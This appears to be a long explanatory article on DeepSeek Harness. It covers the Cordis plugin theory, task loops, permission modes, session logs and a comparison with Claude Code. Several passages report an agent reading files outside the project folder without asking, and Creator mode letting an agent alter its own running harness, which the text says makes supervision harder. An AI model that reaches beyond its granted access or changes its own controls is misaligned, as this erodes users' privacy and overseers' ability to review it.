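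DeepSeek charged for the API but not for the harness, which is good evidence that it wanted to make money from the model. On the same day, it made V4 Pro easier to use in Codex, so it was willing to sell tokens through a competitor's harness. It could therefore sell the model without its own harness becoming a standard.

The fuel comparison also has a weakness, because nothing in DeepSeek Harness tied users to DeepSeek's API. V4 Pro's weights are open, so other companies could sell access to it, including to people using the harness. Users could also connect models from OpenAI and Anthropic, or use Claude Code and Codex as subagents. DeepSeek would therefore have to compete on price and quality of service.

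DeepSeek did not say it aimed to set a standard. On its launch page, it described working with developers on "open-source infrastructure that is reusable and composable". In the project's documentation, as quoted by 钛媒体, it told developers that its own packages were not inherently more important than the community's. It said developers should treat the official code as an example and a source of inspiration, and did not have to follow its direction.

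Every plugin written for DeepSeek Harness depends on interfaces that DeepSeek designed, so the company could spread a standard without ordering anyone to follow it. 钛媒体 described an unverified list of projects admitted to the private test. The list was full of tools for building and connecting agents, which would suit a company trying to attract other developers to its system. But a standard has to be stable enough for others to rely on, and DeepSeek had just warned developers that its interfaces would change.

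钛媒体 also wrote that records of real tasks would flow back to DeepSeek and help train its next models, which would in turn make the harness more attractive. DeepSeek's May job advertisements did show that it wanted the people building its harness and its models to work closely together. But its launch page described the records as something for developers to inspect, search and replay, and did not mention using them for training.

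## How the plugin system works

DeepSeek promised that developers could replace any part of its harness, and the Cordis software has to make this possible. It loads plugins into a running program, connects them and removes them. DeepSeek counts even the harness's tools, storage and sandboxes as plugins. Habr, a technology site, also lists the code that runs shell commands and the rules for when a person must approve an action. The core of Cordis does little except attach and detach plugins and track which ones depend on which.

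Koishi, an open-source framework for building chatbots, had used Cordis for four years by the time DeepSeek released its preview of the harness. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) set out the mathematical theory later, on the day the harness came out. Yifan Shi is affiliated with both Peking University and DeepSeek, and Wei Zhang with Peking University. Tianyi Cui, also written Cui Tianyi, heads the harness team.

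### Why removing a plugin often means a restart

Adding a plugin to a running program is fairly easy. Removing one is harder, because by then it may have added a menu item, opened a network connection, started a timer and subscribed to events from other parts of the program. If any of these remain after the plugin is removed, the program can slow down or crash.

Many programs avoid the problem by restarting. Visual Studio Code, a code editor, runs all its extensions in one process and cannot unload one extension's code separately. To remove an extension that has already run, the editor must restart the process and every other extension in it.

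Shi and colleagues examined the 100 most installed extensions on 9 June 2026 and found that 87 contain code, so removing them requires a restart. The other 13 contain none, as is usual for colour themes and keyboard shortcuts. Only seven of the 100 declare a dependency on another extension that isn't built into the editor.

The first figure follows from how the editor works. Shi and colleagues attribute the low second figure to the editor's design, which gives extensions a fixed set of places to attach and no safe way to build on each other. But the figure would also be low if extension makers had little use for each other's work, and the count alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

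A restart throws away everything the process held in memory, such as caches, open connections and half-finished computations. Rebuilding it takes seconds to minutes, which is a nuisance in an editor and worse in an agent halfway through a long job. Shi and colleagues also suggest that a future harness could let the agent write and install changes to its own parts while it works, though they did not test this. Frequent restarts would interrupt such an agent, and a faulty change could disable the process needed to repair it.

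### Two kinds of composability

The paper splits the problem in two. **Temporal composability** means that unloading a plugin from a running program completely and safely undoes its changes to the shared environment. **Spatial composability** means that plugins can declare what they need from each other, and the system starts and stops them as those dependencies become available or unavailable.

A program might clean up completely after a storage plugin but leave a second plugin trying to save files to it. It might also stop the second plugin in time but leave the storage plugin's timers running.

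In programming-language theory, an "effect" is a change that code makes to its surroundings, and a "coeffect" is something that code requires from them. Researchers have mostly used these ideas to check a program before it runs. That doesn't work for a plugin that somebody installs later, so Cordis tracks effects and coeffects while the program is running.

### Revertible effects

Shi and colleagues treat everything that plugins share as one state, which they call the context. It includes the list of tools, the settings, the available services and so on. In Cordis, a function that changes the state must also return an inverse, a second function that undoes the change. If *s* is the state before the change and *s′* the state after it, then

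*e*(*s*) = (*s′*, *g*), where *g*(*s′*) = *s*.

Here *e* is the effect and *g* is its inverse, which only has to work on the state that the change produced. Suppose a plugin switches the colour theme to "light". The inverse must restore the previous theme, which might have been "dark" or "blue". No single undo function covers both cases, so the plugin has to supply the inverse when it makes the change.

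A plugin usually makes several changes as it loads. Cordis combines the inverses into one stored undo function, φ:

| Change | State afterwards | Stored undo function φ |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | *s*₀ | do nothing |
| Open a connection | *s*₁ | *g*₁ |
| Add a tool to the list | *s*₂ | *g*₁ ∘ *g*₂ |
| Start a timer | *s*₃ | *g*₁ ∘ *g*₂ ∘ *g*₃ |

The symbol ∘ means that the function on the right runs first. To unload the plugin, Cordis applies φ to the current state:

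*g*₁(*g*₂(*g*₃(*s*₃))) = *g*₁(*g*₂(*s*₂)) = *g*₁(*s*₁) = *s*₀

Changes are undone in reverse order, so each inverse is applied to exactly the state it was made for. In every row of the table, applying φ to the current state gives *s*₀. Another change turns *s* into *s′* and φ into φ ∘ *g*, where *g* is the inverse of that change. The result is still *s*₀, because φ(*g*(*s′*)) = φ(*s*) = *s*₀.

The developer therefore writes one small inverse for each basic change instead of an uninstall routine for the whole plugin. Cordis can also stop between two changes. If the timer fails to start, Cordis applies *g*₁ ∘ *g*₂, returns to *s*₀ and marks the plugin as failed.

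In practice, "returns to *s*₀" means returning to a state equivalent to *s*₀, because a program that frees a block of memory doesn't put the rest of its memory back into the old arrangement. Shi and colleagues count two states as equivalent if no sequence of permitted operations could distinguish them, and their results hold when equivalent states are treated as the same.

### Several plugins changing the same thing

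So far only one plugin has touched the state. Now suppose plugin A makes the change *f*_A, plugin B makes the change *f*_B, and someone removes A. A's inverse, *g*_A, was made for a state without B's change in it. It still works if *g*_A and *f*_B can trade places:

*g*_A(*f*_B(*f*_A(*s*))) = *f*_B(*g*_A(*f*_A(*s*))) = *f*_B(*s*)

The resulting state has only B's change. Operations that can swap order like this "commute", and much of the paper is about making sure they do.

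Whether removing one plugin's tool affects another plugin depends on how the service stores its entries. Suppose two plugins each add a tool called "search" to a list that holds only names. When the first plugin removes "search", the second plugin's tool disappears too. If each entry has its own identifier, either plugin can remove its own tool without affecting the other's.

Whether two operations commute also depends on what the service reveals. Under POSIX, a standard for operating systems, a program that opens a file must get the lowest free file number. If two plugins open files in the opposite order, they get different numbers, so the operations don't commute. A request for memory may return any free address, so two such requests can commute as long as nothing compares the addresses. The designer of a service can sometimes make operations commute by hiding a detail that nobody needs.

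Some operations can't be reordered without changing the result, such as a chain of filters that each alter a request before passing it on. Shi and colleagues handle these cases with declared dependencies, which determine which plugin starts first.

### Reactive coeffects

Every plugin lists by name the services it needs. It can run when active plugins provide every service on that list.

Whenever *P* changes, Cordis checks each plugin that the change might affect. If something was missing before the change and nothing is missing after it, the change is "activating" and Cordis loads the plugin. In the opposite case, the change is "deactivating" and Cordis unloads the plugin by running its stored inverses. Any other change is "neutral", and Cordis leaves the plugin alone.

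If a service that a plugin needs is missing, the plugin waits for it instead of raising an error, so nobody has to work out the right order for loading fifty plugins.

Cordis also records which plugin provides each service. It gives every running plugin a number that it never reuses. When the number of a service's provider changes, Cordis reloads the plugins that depend on that service, even if the new provider offers exactly the same thing. A provider that overwrites its own service in place keeps its number, so Cordis doesn't reload its dependents.

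Two plugins that depend on each other will both wait forever. Cordis can detect this from their declarations before either one runs, but a developer has to fix it by splitting them up. In the paper's example, a web server needs an access controller to check requests, and the access controller needs the server so that people can change its rules. Shi and colleagues divide the pair into two independent cores and two small connecting plugins, one for each direction. More connectors are needed when many parts all depend on each other, and five parts could need as many as 20.

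### A worked example: replacing a storage plugin

Suppose a developer adds a plugin that gives the model a tool for saving notes about a project. The plugin needs a service called "storage". At first, another plugin provides this service by writing to the disk. Later, the developer replaces that second plugin with one that uses a database.

| Event | Disk storage | Notes tool | Database storage |
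|---|---|---|---|
| Developer loads the notes tool | absent | inactive | absent |
| Developer loads disk storage | active | loads, then active | absent |
| Developer removes disk storage | unloading, but waiting | unloading | absent |
| Notes tool finishes unloading | runs its inverses | inactive | absent |
| Developer loads database storage | gone | loads, then active | active |

The notes tool loads first, but no storage is available, so it waits. When disk storage becomes active, this change activates the notes tool, and Cordis records disk storage as the tool's provider. The tool then opens a notebook file through the storage service and adds "save note" to the list of tools that the model may call. Cordis now holds two inverses for the notes tool, one that closes the notebook and one that removes "save note" from the list.

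To remove disk storage, Cordis first marks it as unloading. No other plugin can then start using it, but it still works for the plugins that already do. This lets the notes tool close its notebook properly. The change deactivates the notes tool, so Cordis takes "save note" off the list and then closes the notebook. Cordis withdraws the storage service and runs disk storage's own inverses only after the notes tool is inactive.

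Database storage then provides a service with the same name. The notes tool reloads with the database as its provider, opens a new notebook and puts "save note" back on the list. The harness keeps running throughout, and plugins that don't use storage don't change.

During the swap, however, the model can't use "save note" until the database is ready. Anything the notes tool kept only in its own memory is lost, because Cordis reloads a plugin from a clean start. Some older systems for updating running programs carry such data over with conversion code that developers write by hand. Shi and colleagues leave carrying data over for future work. The saved notes stay on the disk unless somebody copies them into the database.

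A developer who can't accept the gap can put a "broker" between the notes tool and the two storage plugins. The notes tool depends on the broker, and both storage plugins register with it. The developer can then start the database, gradually shift requests to it, and remove disk storage without reloading the notes tool.

Developers can describe the plugins they want in a configuration file instead of issuing these commands one at a time, and Cordis works out the smallest set of changes needed to match it. It can also reload a plugin whenever its source code changes. If the new code fails to load, perhaps because of a typing error, Cordis restores the previous version.

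### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems extend these ideas from a single plugin to a whole system in which many plugins load and unload at once.

By the recovery theorem, when Cordis unloads a plugin, the shared state is equivalent to what the other plugins' actions would have produced on their own. The proof has three main conditions: every inverse undoes its change, operations on the same service commute, and plugins share state only through the context.

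According to the ordering theorem, a plugin starts only when everything it needs is available, and a provider withdraws a service only after every plugin using it has finished unloading. This is why the notes tool could still close its notebook. A related result shows that if a provider changes while a plugin is loading, the plugin either finishes loading with its original providers or unloads and leaves nothing behind.

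By the progress theorem, this waiting can't bring the system to a halt as long as no plugins depend on each other in a circle. Disk storage may have to wait for the notes tool to leave, and the notes tool may have to wait for a plugin that uses it, but without a circle the chain ends at a plugin that nothing else is using. That plugin can always leave, and the others can then follow in turn.

The theorem also limits a plugin to at most (*K* + 3)(*V* + 1) steps, where *K* is the maximum number of steps it takes to load and *V* is the number of times its set of available providers changes. After the developer removes disk storage, the notes tool has *K* = 2 and *V* = 1, so its limit is 10 steps. It needs only two, one to stop and one to unload. The total across all plugins is finite only if there are finitely many of them, which excludes a plugin that keeps creating copies of itself.

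The last main result, confluence, is the most useful for a developer. Once the system settles, its state depends only on the final configuration. Somebody who tries three storage plugins and goes back to the first ends up with the same state as somebody who never switched. This again requires that there are no circular dependencies, and that every active plugin provides all the services it has declared. The result doesn't cover plugins that failed to load, since whether a plugin loads can depend on when it started.

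Cordis doesn't check the first two conditions for recovery. A developer can return an inverse that does nothing, and Cordis will still store and run it. If the notes plugin starts a timer and the inverse doesn't stop the timer, it keeps running and the theorem no longer applies.

Cordis supplies the inverse for common operations, such as providing a service or loading another plugin, so the risk is mostly in changes for which developers have to write the inverse themselves. The theorems are useful because they reduce the hard question of whether a whole system cleans up after itself to many easy ones about single changes, though each inverse still has to be correct.

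### How new the idea is

A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, found the paper useful, "but not that useful". The reader thought people could skim it if they already knew older systems such as OSGi, a plugin platform for Java, and useEffect, a feature of the web library React that pairs a change with its clean-up.

Shi and colleagues discuss OSGi and React. Software built on OSGi could already start and stop components as services came and went, but developers had to write the clean-up as a separate routine, which was easy to forget. It also had no good way to wait for a slow clean-up that still needed the service being removed. React keeps each change and its clean-up together, but developers can't combine these pairs freely or use them inside loops and conditions.

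The reader has a point about the individual ideas, but Cordis combines them. Its most important addition is the orderly withdrawal in the storage example, where the provider waits for its users to finish. This is a practical improvement for a harness whose plugins connect to remote models and databases, where clean-up can be slow.

### What Koishi shows

The main evidence that Cordis works in practice is Koishi, which has more than 4,000 community plugins. Some connect it to messaging services or databases, and many add features for chatbot users. Administrators can switch off a plugin from a control panel while the bot is running. If they change the database, only the plugins that depend on it reload. The control panel is a second Cordis application that runs in a web browser instead of on a server.

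Koishi's plugin developers mostly don't know each other, and a plugin and the database driver it needs often come from different people. This is good evidence that ordinary developers can work with declared dependencies. The editor extensions provided little evidence of that.

It shows much less about how well the system works. Shi and colleagues call it an "existence-and-adoption result" and did not compare Koishi with a similar framework built another way. They give no figures for how much Cordis slows a program down, how much time it saves developers, or how often a plugin leaves something behind. Koishi also runs on version 3 of Cordis, while the paper describes version 4, which has a redesigned loader and refined rules for effects and dependencies. DeepSeek Harness uses version 4, so four years of experience with Koishi support the general design more than the specific version it uses.

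The paper also claims more broadly that the approach isn't tied to TypeScript, the language of both Koishi and the harness. There is some support for this in *cordis-rs*, a version of Cordis for Rust, which is a very different language. It reproduces the automatic loading, unloading and clean-up "as closely as Rust allows".

### What lies outside the guarantee

Cordis can undo a change only if the system has exclusive control of what it changed and can restore it. Everything else is outside what Shi and colleagues call the system boundary. The boundary includes a temporary file that only the program can reach, but not a file that other programs read or write.

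Cordis can undo only part of many plugin actions. If a plugin opens a connection and sends a message, Cordis can close the connection afterwards, but it can't take back the message. Similarly, if a plugin opens a file and writes to it, Cordis can close the file, but the written data remains.

This is a large exception for a coding agent, because the code it edits is normally in a folder that the developer's editor and other tools also use. If an agent uses a plugin to rewrite ten files and the developer then removes the plugin, the files stay rewritten. The developer can undo the changes with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code.

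Shi and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with actions outside the boundary. A system can hold back a message until it is certain that nothing will need undoing, or it can compensate afterwards, as a shop does when it refunds a payment. But a refund doesn't restore the exact earlier state, so the proofs don't automatically cover it.

Cordis also gives only limited protection against buggy or malicious plugins. Plugins usually reach services through the context, which blocks access to anything they haven't declared. An administrator can read the declarations before running a plugin and tighten them, for example by giving a community plugin read-only access to a database. This works for plugins that have bugs but aren't malicious. A malicious plugin running in the same process can bypass the context and reach the underlying objects directly. Containing it is largely up to the harness, which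 would have to run the plugin behind a separate barrier, such as a sandboxed process.

Cordis connects plugins by the name of a service and doesn't check what the service does. If a new version of a storage plugin changes how its "save" command works, the notes tool still loads because the name still matches, but it may then fail or do the wrong thing without showing an error. Two unrelated plugins could also use the name "storage" for different services.

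One commenter on Hacker News complained of "plugin fatigue" from products that work well for six months and then fill up with incompatible and abandoned add-ons. Cordis tries to prevent this with version numbers. A plugin can state which versions of another package it works with, and the installer can reject a bad match. This system depends on developers numbering their versions honestly. It also usually limits an application to one version of each package, so a plugin that needs the old storage interface can't run beside one that needs the new one.

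## How DeepSeek Harness carries out a task

Once Cordis has loaded the plugins, DeepSeek Harness runs a task in much the same loop as any other coding agent. DeepSeek calls everything that follows one user message a "turn". According to Habr, a turn consists of "steps", each with one request to the model, the tool calls in the model's reply, and the results of those calls.

### A short task from start to finish

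DeepSeek's product page shows the record of a small session in a folder with three text files, nav-a.md, nav-b.md and README.md. The user asks the model to print NAVIGATION_OK with a shell command, read the two "nav" files, and reply with the single word FIRST_DONE. The task is artificial and was probably a test of the interface, but longer jobs work the same way.

The harness first puts together the model's input, including the tool descriptions. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions, then adds the user's message, followed by a block of context with the rules for the folder, a list of available skills and a snapshot of the environment. If the project has an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, where developers keep instructions for coding agents, the harness reads that too.

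This order helps with caching. The environment snapshot can change between turns, but it comes after the system prompt, so a change doesn't affect the cached text above it. Since version 0.1.5, the harness can also update the system prompt and keep the existing cache, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases Harness 0.1.5 with V4.1 Flash support* (2026).

The model states its plan in a sentence and makes three tool calls, one to run the shell command and two to read the files. Before a tool runs, a plugin can check or reject the call, and the harness applies its permission rules. After the tool runs, another plugin can remove sensitive text from the result before the harness records it. The shell command took 34 milliseconds.

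The three calls appear under a single message from the model, so they probably belong to one step. In the next step the model receives all three results and replies "FIRST_DONE". That reply contains no tool call, so the harness ends the turn.

The user then asks for a summary of both files. The model doesn't need to open them again, because their contents are still in its input from the first turn. It writes the summary, then lists the files in the folder, searches them for "NAVIGATION", reads README.md and reports that it has checked its work. The user did not ask for these checks.

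### Edits and approvals

The recorded session doesn't change any files, but the product page also has an example of a finished edit to label.ts, a file with a function that returned whatever name it received. The model replaced one line with two, so the function now removes spaces from both ends of the name and returns "Untitled" if nothing is left. The harness displays the removed and added lines for the user to review.

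Two separate controls apply to an edit like this: the sandbox, and the approval setting, which determines whether a person has to confirm an action. Users normally choose both together:

- **Read Only** doesn't let the agent change files.
- **Workspace Write** lets it change files in the open project folder, and the harness asks the user about actions that need approval.
- **Full access** removes the sandbox limits and the approval requests.

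With Workspace Write, the sandbox allows the edit to label.ts because the file is in the project folder. The product page shows this setting already selected. *DeepSeek Harness vs Claude Code in 2026* (Varshisth, 2026) gives read-only as the default in the configuration. Both sources can be right if the web interface starts with a looser setting than the configuration default. Varshisth also found that the harness won't run if the user has asked for a sandbox and none is available.

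Workspace Write limits only what the agent can change, so it can still read files elsewhere on the computer. *DeepSeek Harness Review* (Fidanov, 2026) describes a session in which the agent began by opening a note far outside the project folder, without asking. This did no harm, because Fidanov had given it the note's text as the starting point for the task. But the agent could have opened a file of passwords in the same way.

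Fidanov's task was also a more realistic test of the loop. He asked V4-Flash to build a tool that would save dictated notes. The model worked for just over six minutes, taking 39 steps and making 44 tool calls. It stopped twice to ask him a multiple-choice question, and he thought both were the right questions to ask. A turn ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is correct. This one ended normally, but the finished tool sent everything he dictated to the notes file, so he could no longer dictate into any other program. The agent fixed this after he explained the problem.

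### The four modes

The user chooses one of four modes when starting a session and must start a new session to switch, according to DeepakNess' *Trying the New DeepSeek Harness*.

| Mode | What the model can use | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | File editing, shell, search, skills, planning, subagents and other tools | Everyday work |
| Code | The same tools, combined in a program that the model writes | Long jobs with many predictable steps |
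| Minimal | A shell and a file editor | Testing models |
| Creator | The Standard tools, and tools for inspecting and extending the harness | Building plugins and new modes |

Code mode reduces the number of requests to the model. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of input and needs five tool calls, one after another, each of which adds 2,000 tokens. In Standard mode, the harness makes six requests, with 10,000 + 12,000 + … + 20,000 = 90,000 input tokens. In Code mode, the model writes one program that makes all five calls, so the harness makes two requests, with 10,000 + 20,000 = 30,000 input tokens.

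The cost saving is smaller, because most of the repeated text comes from the cache. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as 27,000 full-price tokens in Standard mode and 21,000 in Code mode, a saving of about 22%. The program can save more by returning only the part of the results that the model needs. The user also waits for four fewer replies in Code mode.

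Code mode wouldn't have helped much with DeepSeek's recorded session. The command to run and the files to read were clear from the start, so the model could request all three at once in Standard mode. Code mode is better suited to finding every file that contains an old function name and changing the name in each one, because a program can use the search results to make the later calls. Separate calls work better when the model has to interpret a result before going on. DeepSeek now also calls Code mode PTC, short for "programmatic tool-calling".

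Minimal mode is the bare setup in which DeepSeek had tested V4-Flash. The model could still complete the recorded session in this mode, since a shell can print text, display files and search them. The Batch's *GLM-5.3’s Exploits, AI Models and Hardware Speed Up, DeepSeek’s New Agent Harness* reports that DeepSeek also used Minimal mode for its August tests of V4 Pro. Because DeepSeek has published the harness, others can repeat the public tests with the same setup. AgentPedia's *DeepSeek Harness v0.1 plugin agent guide* warns against attributing differences between Standard and Minimal runs to the model.

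Creator mode lets the agent extend the program it is running in. In DeepSeek's example, the user types one sentence asking for a Pomodoro timer, which divides work into timed stretches with breaks. The agent reads instructions for writing plugins and inspects the running harness to find a place for a floating window. It then writes a 638-line program and a short description file, installs the plugin, corrects a few lines and checks that the timer is running. The task takes 5 minutes and 24 seconds, and the timer appears in the same window as the conversation.

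Shi and colleagues suggested in the Cordis paper that an agent might one day change its own harness while it works, and Creator mode already does a simple version of this. This ability makes the agent harder to supervise. Varshisth warns that the software a person reviewed at turn 10 may differ from what is running at turn 400. The feature is optional and requires approval, but approval is little use if nobody is watching, so he recommends leaving it off for unattended work.

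### One log for every session

The harness keeps a log of each session and only adds to the end of it. DeepSeek promises that the log contains everything the model receives, including system prompts, tool results and any context the harness inserts. The log also contains the model's reasoning and the scheduling of subagents.

Many programs keep the working conversation in memory and save a copy for later. DeepSeek Harness instead builds the model's input from the log. If the log contains the events *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ, the next input is

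input = *P*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ),

where *P* stands for the rules that turn recorded events into text for the model. Varshisth found a check in the code that compares every outgoing request with the one the log should produce. If a plugin tried to slip in an instruction without recording it, the two would not match.

DeepSeek uses the same log for four features that might otherwise need separate records:

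| Feature | What the harness does | Example from the recorded session |
|---|---|---|
| Resume | Reads the log and adds new events to the end | The user returns the next day and asks for a longer summary |
| Fork (branch) | Starts another session from an earlier point | The user goes back to the end of the first turn and asks for a translation instead |
| Search | Looks through the recorded events | The user finds the command that printed NAVIGATION_OK |
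| Replay | Goes through the recorded events again | A developer checks whether a new version of the harness still handles them correctly |

Replay is especially useful for testing the harness. DeepSeek's developers keep recorded sessions with the source code and test changes using a stand-in that returns the model's recorded replies. These tests need no API key, incur no token charges, and avoid the variation in a real model's answers. They can show that the harness still works, but not whether a new system prompt would improve the model's work, because the stand-in's replies are fixed.

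The log records the conversation but doesn't back up the project. If a user branches from a point before the edit to label.ts, the model's input no longer includes the edit, but the log alone doesn't restore the old line in the file. The user would normally use version control for that.

Users can read the log in a part of the interface called Trajectory, which lists every turn, step and tool call with its duration and token use. DeepakNess called it the most transparent agent interface he had used. But a complete record of a coding session can contain private code, customer data and passwords, so uploading session logs by default is a privacy problem. Varshisth advises developers to keep the logs out of their shared code and delete them after a set time.

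### Subagents, skills and scheduled tasks

An agent can divide a large job among subagents, each with its own session. When DeepakNess asked for a review of all the code and text of his website, the harness started six subagents in parallel. One read 161 blog posts, another read 491 notes, and the rest covered the scripts, data, templates and main pages. He could follow the progress of each from a menu.

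Using subagents is faster than having one agent read everything, and it keeps most of the material out of the main agent's input. It can also cause mistakes if a subagent lacks information that the main agent has. Version 0.1.5 let the main agent and its subagents send messages to each other. It also added Agent Teams, an experimental plugin for coordinating several agents on one job, which is off by default.

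Skills are sets of written instructions for particular kinds of work. The model's input normally includes only a short description of each skill, and the agent opens the full instructions when a task needs them. In the timer example, the agent loaded a skill on plugin development before writing any code. The format came from Anthropic. Upstash, a database company, offers the same skills for DeepSeek Harness as for other agents.

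Another experimental plugin runs tasks on a schedule. In DeepSeek's example, the user asks for a report on a project's notes every Friday at 17:00 Beijing time. The model turns this request into a tool call containing its text, a title, the time, the time zone and the number 5 for Friday. The harness then displays the scheduled task so the user can check it.

A scheduled task normally runs only when the user's computer is awake. Fidanov suggests using a hosted service or an always-on second machine to run an agent while the laptop is asleep.

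### Using Claude and other models

The research site Amplifying lists DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the companies whose models work with the harness. To use Claude, a user can select Anthropic in the settings and enter an API key. Claude then runs with DeepSeek's tools, permissions and session log, and Anthropic charges for the tokens.

The user can also keep a cheaper model as the main agent and give certain jobs to Claude Code as a subagent. The harness's plugin for this installs its own copy of Claude Code and uses the user's existing Anthropic login. Claude Code receives only a written task and the location of the project folder, so the task has to include any other information Claude Code needs. One setting makes Claude Code return a plan without carrying it out, so a developer could have Claude plan a difficult change and then DeepSeek's model write the code.

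Other services can be harder to connect because the harness may send requests in a form they reject, even when the address and key are correct. For example, it labels the system prompt as coming from the "developer" when it uses certain reasoning models, and some services don't accept that label. Fidanov had to correct this in a settings file. He wrote his review for DeepInfra, which sells access to models, so he had a reason to make the connection work and to recommend the result.

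A bad match can also go unnoticed. Fidanov cites a test by another provider, Atlas Cloud, in which one run took 422 seconds and a similar one took 153. Atlas Cloud traced the difference to the harness using the wrong format for the model's reasoning. The address and key were correct, so an ordinary connection test wouldn't have found the problem.

### Feature comparison with Claude Code

Claude Code has changed a lot since DeepSeek chose it as a benchmark in May. This comparison uses descriptions of DeepSeek Harness from August to November and Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, including *How Claude Code works* and *Permission modes*.

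| Feature | DeepSeek Harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Open source (MIT) | Proprietary |
| Models | DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and many others | Claude; others work through a changed API address |
| Interfaces | Desktop app, local web page, command line, Python | Terminal, desktop app, code editors, browser, Slack, automated build systems |
| Permissions | Read Only, Workspace Write or Full access, with a separate approval setting | Auto, Manual, Accept edits, Plan and two special modes, with a separate sandbox |
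| Extensions | Plugins that can replace any part, including the agent loop; skills; MCP | Plugins that add commands, agents, skills and hooks; MCP |
| Subagents | Its own, Claude Code, Codex and others | Its own, with a fresh start or a copy of the conversation |
| Logs | Everything the model sees, in an append-only log | Messages, tool uses and results, in local text files |
| Undoing file edits | Usually through version control | Automatic snapshots before each edit |

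MCP is the Model Context Protocol, which DeepSeek mentioned in its job advertisements. Hooks are commands that run automatically at certain points, such as before a tool call.

For most people, the biggest practical difference between DeepSeek Harness and Claude Code is the choice of models. DeepSeek Harness supports competitors' models as a normal feature. To use other companies' models in Claude Code, users have to redirect its requests. Scripts such as DeepClaude, described in AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), do this for them. Some features may then be missing. For example, Claude Code starts in Manual mode if the model doesn't support Auto mode.

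Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness also differ in their starting permissions. In recent versions of Claude Code, most sessions begin in Auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. This avoids frequent interruptions, but Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety". DeepSeek's usual setting leaves approvals to a person, though DeepSeek also lists an experimental plugin called "Auto approval review", which suggests that it is moving toward automated review too.

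Anthropic says Claude Code asks for permission to read files outside the project folder, but in Fidanov's session DeepSeek Harness read such files without asking. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can return both the conversation and the files to an earlier state. These copies cover only the agent's file edits, not other changes such as those to a remote database. They would still help someone who doesn't use version control carefully.

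Claude Code can run tasks, including scheduled ones, on Anthropic's computers, so the user's machine can be off. DeepSeek Harness users have to provide a machine themselves, which is more work but suits companies that want to control where the agent runs.

Being able to replace the agent loop matters mainly to people who build agents. Noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), a study of the source code, found that the loop is a single entry in a configuration file. A company could substitute its own without maintaining a separate version of the whole harness.

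DeepSeek's fuller log is especially useful to developers investigating an agent's strange behavior, because it shows exactly what was in the model's input, including text that neither the user nor the model wrote. Claude Code also inserts reminders and project instructions into the conversation. Anthropic documents these insertions and lets developers export detailed traces, but it doesn't promise that the saved session alone will reproduce each request. Both logs are equally useful for resuming an earlier session.

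Several other differences between the two programs are mostly in terminology. Both can resume and branch a session, load skills in the same format and connect to MCP tools, and both have separate controls for approval and sandboxing. DeepSeek Harness can also run hooks written for Claude Code, so developers who switch can keep much of their setup.

Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness use some of the same names for different things. A Claude Code plugin adds features around a core that Anthropic controls, while a DeepSeek Harness plugin can replace the core. Anthropic's "Minimal mode" starts Claude Code without loading the user's extensions and project instructions. DeepSeek uses the same name for a test setup with two tools.

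## The desktop app and the Super-Agent prototype, September and October 2026

DeepSeek wrote version 0.1 of its harness for people who build agents. By the end of September it was offering the same software as a desktop app for everyday office work, and on 31 October it published a prototype that takes coding tasks from a whole team's messages.

### Version 0.1.5 and V4.1 Flash

TechNode reported a limited beta of a new model, V4.1 Flash, on 9 September and its formal launch a day later. The model accepts images as well as text.

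DeepSeek released version 0.1.5 of the harness at the same time and tuned it for V4.1 Flash, with support in the Standard, Code and Minimal modes. Users could now upload images and PDFs for the model to read, and preview documents, web pages, code and pictures in a sidebar. These features help much more with writing a report than with fixing a bug from the command line. DeepSeek also standardised the points where plugins attach to the harness and improved its performance in long sessions.

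According to TechNode, DeepSeek also began routing requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash. Developers who had chosen Pro could therefore get answers from Flash instead, only four weeks after the finished version of Pro came out. The change also made the tuning more important, because more people using the harness would be running Flash.

### A desktop app for everyday work

Users started the August version with a typed command, which was easy for programmers but would have put off many non-programmers, such as accountants. At the end of September, DeepSeek released an ordinary desktop app for Windows and for Macs with Apple chips. It also moved the harness from a developer preview to a public preview.

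DeepSeek had aimed its August launch page at "agent harness developers". Its product page now offered the harness for "everyday tasks, coding, or your own harness", in that order. The page's sample sessions included quarterly slides, a sales report and data analysis, and its sample files included Word documents and Excel spreadsheets as well as code. Users could view a finished document in the app and ask for changes in the same conversation. Scheduled tasks, such as the weekly report on project notes, and voice input were available as experimental plugins. DeepSeek still warned that the harness's core plugins and interfaces were changing.

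Liang Wenfeng had already told investors that he wanted to take this direction. *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent* (Rhea, 2026) quotes him as saying at a private meeting that the most reasonable course in China for now was to focus entirely on general agents.

### Claude Code or Claude Cowork?

Reporters disagreed about which Anthropic product DeepSeek was trying to match. TechNode named Claude Cowork in an August headline, while Bloomberg named Claude Code that month and again in November. Both comparisons are well founded. Deli Chen had called Claude Code the benchmark, but DeepSeek's job advertisements also asked for experience with Cowork, and the harness combines the functions of both products in one program.

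After the desktop app's release, Cowork was a closer match than Claude Code for much of what DeepSeek advertised. But Cowork also operates other applications, while DeepSeek's examples mostly involve creating and changing files.

DeepSeek Harness's mistakes are also harder to notice and undo in office work than in programming. It usually relies on version control to undo edits, and few office workers use version control for their spreadsheets. They also have no equivalent of a software project's automatic tests, so a wrong formula can go unnoticed.

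### Super-Agent's router and workers

On the evening of 31 October, the harness team published a long article on WeChat about a design it called Super-Agent. It had put a prototype's code on GitHub 24 minutes earlier. Cui Tianyi has explained that "super" means "above" in the name because a super-agent, unlike a subagent, is a layer above the agents that do the work.

The design starts from the number of active sessions one person can follow at once, which according to DeepSeek's article is usually only three to five. Each session has information only about its own task, so the user has to remember which session has what and pass information between them. According to the prototype's manual, quoted in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* (Constantin, 2026), the aim is to be as useful as it can while taking up "as little human attention as possible".

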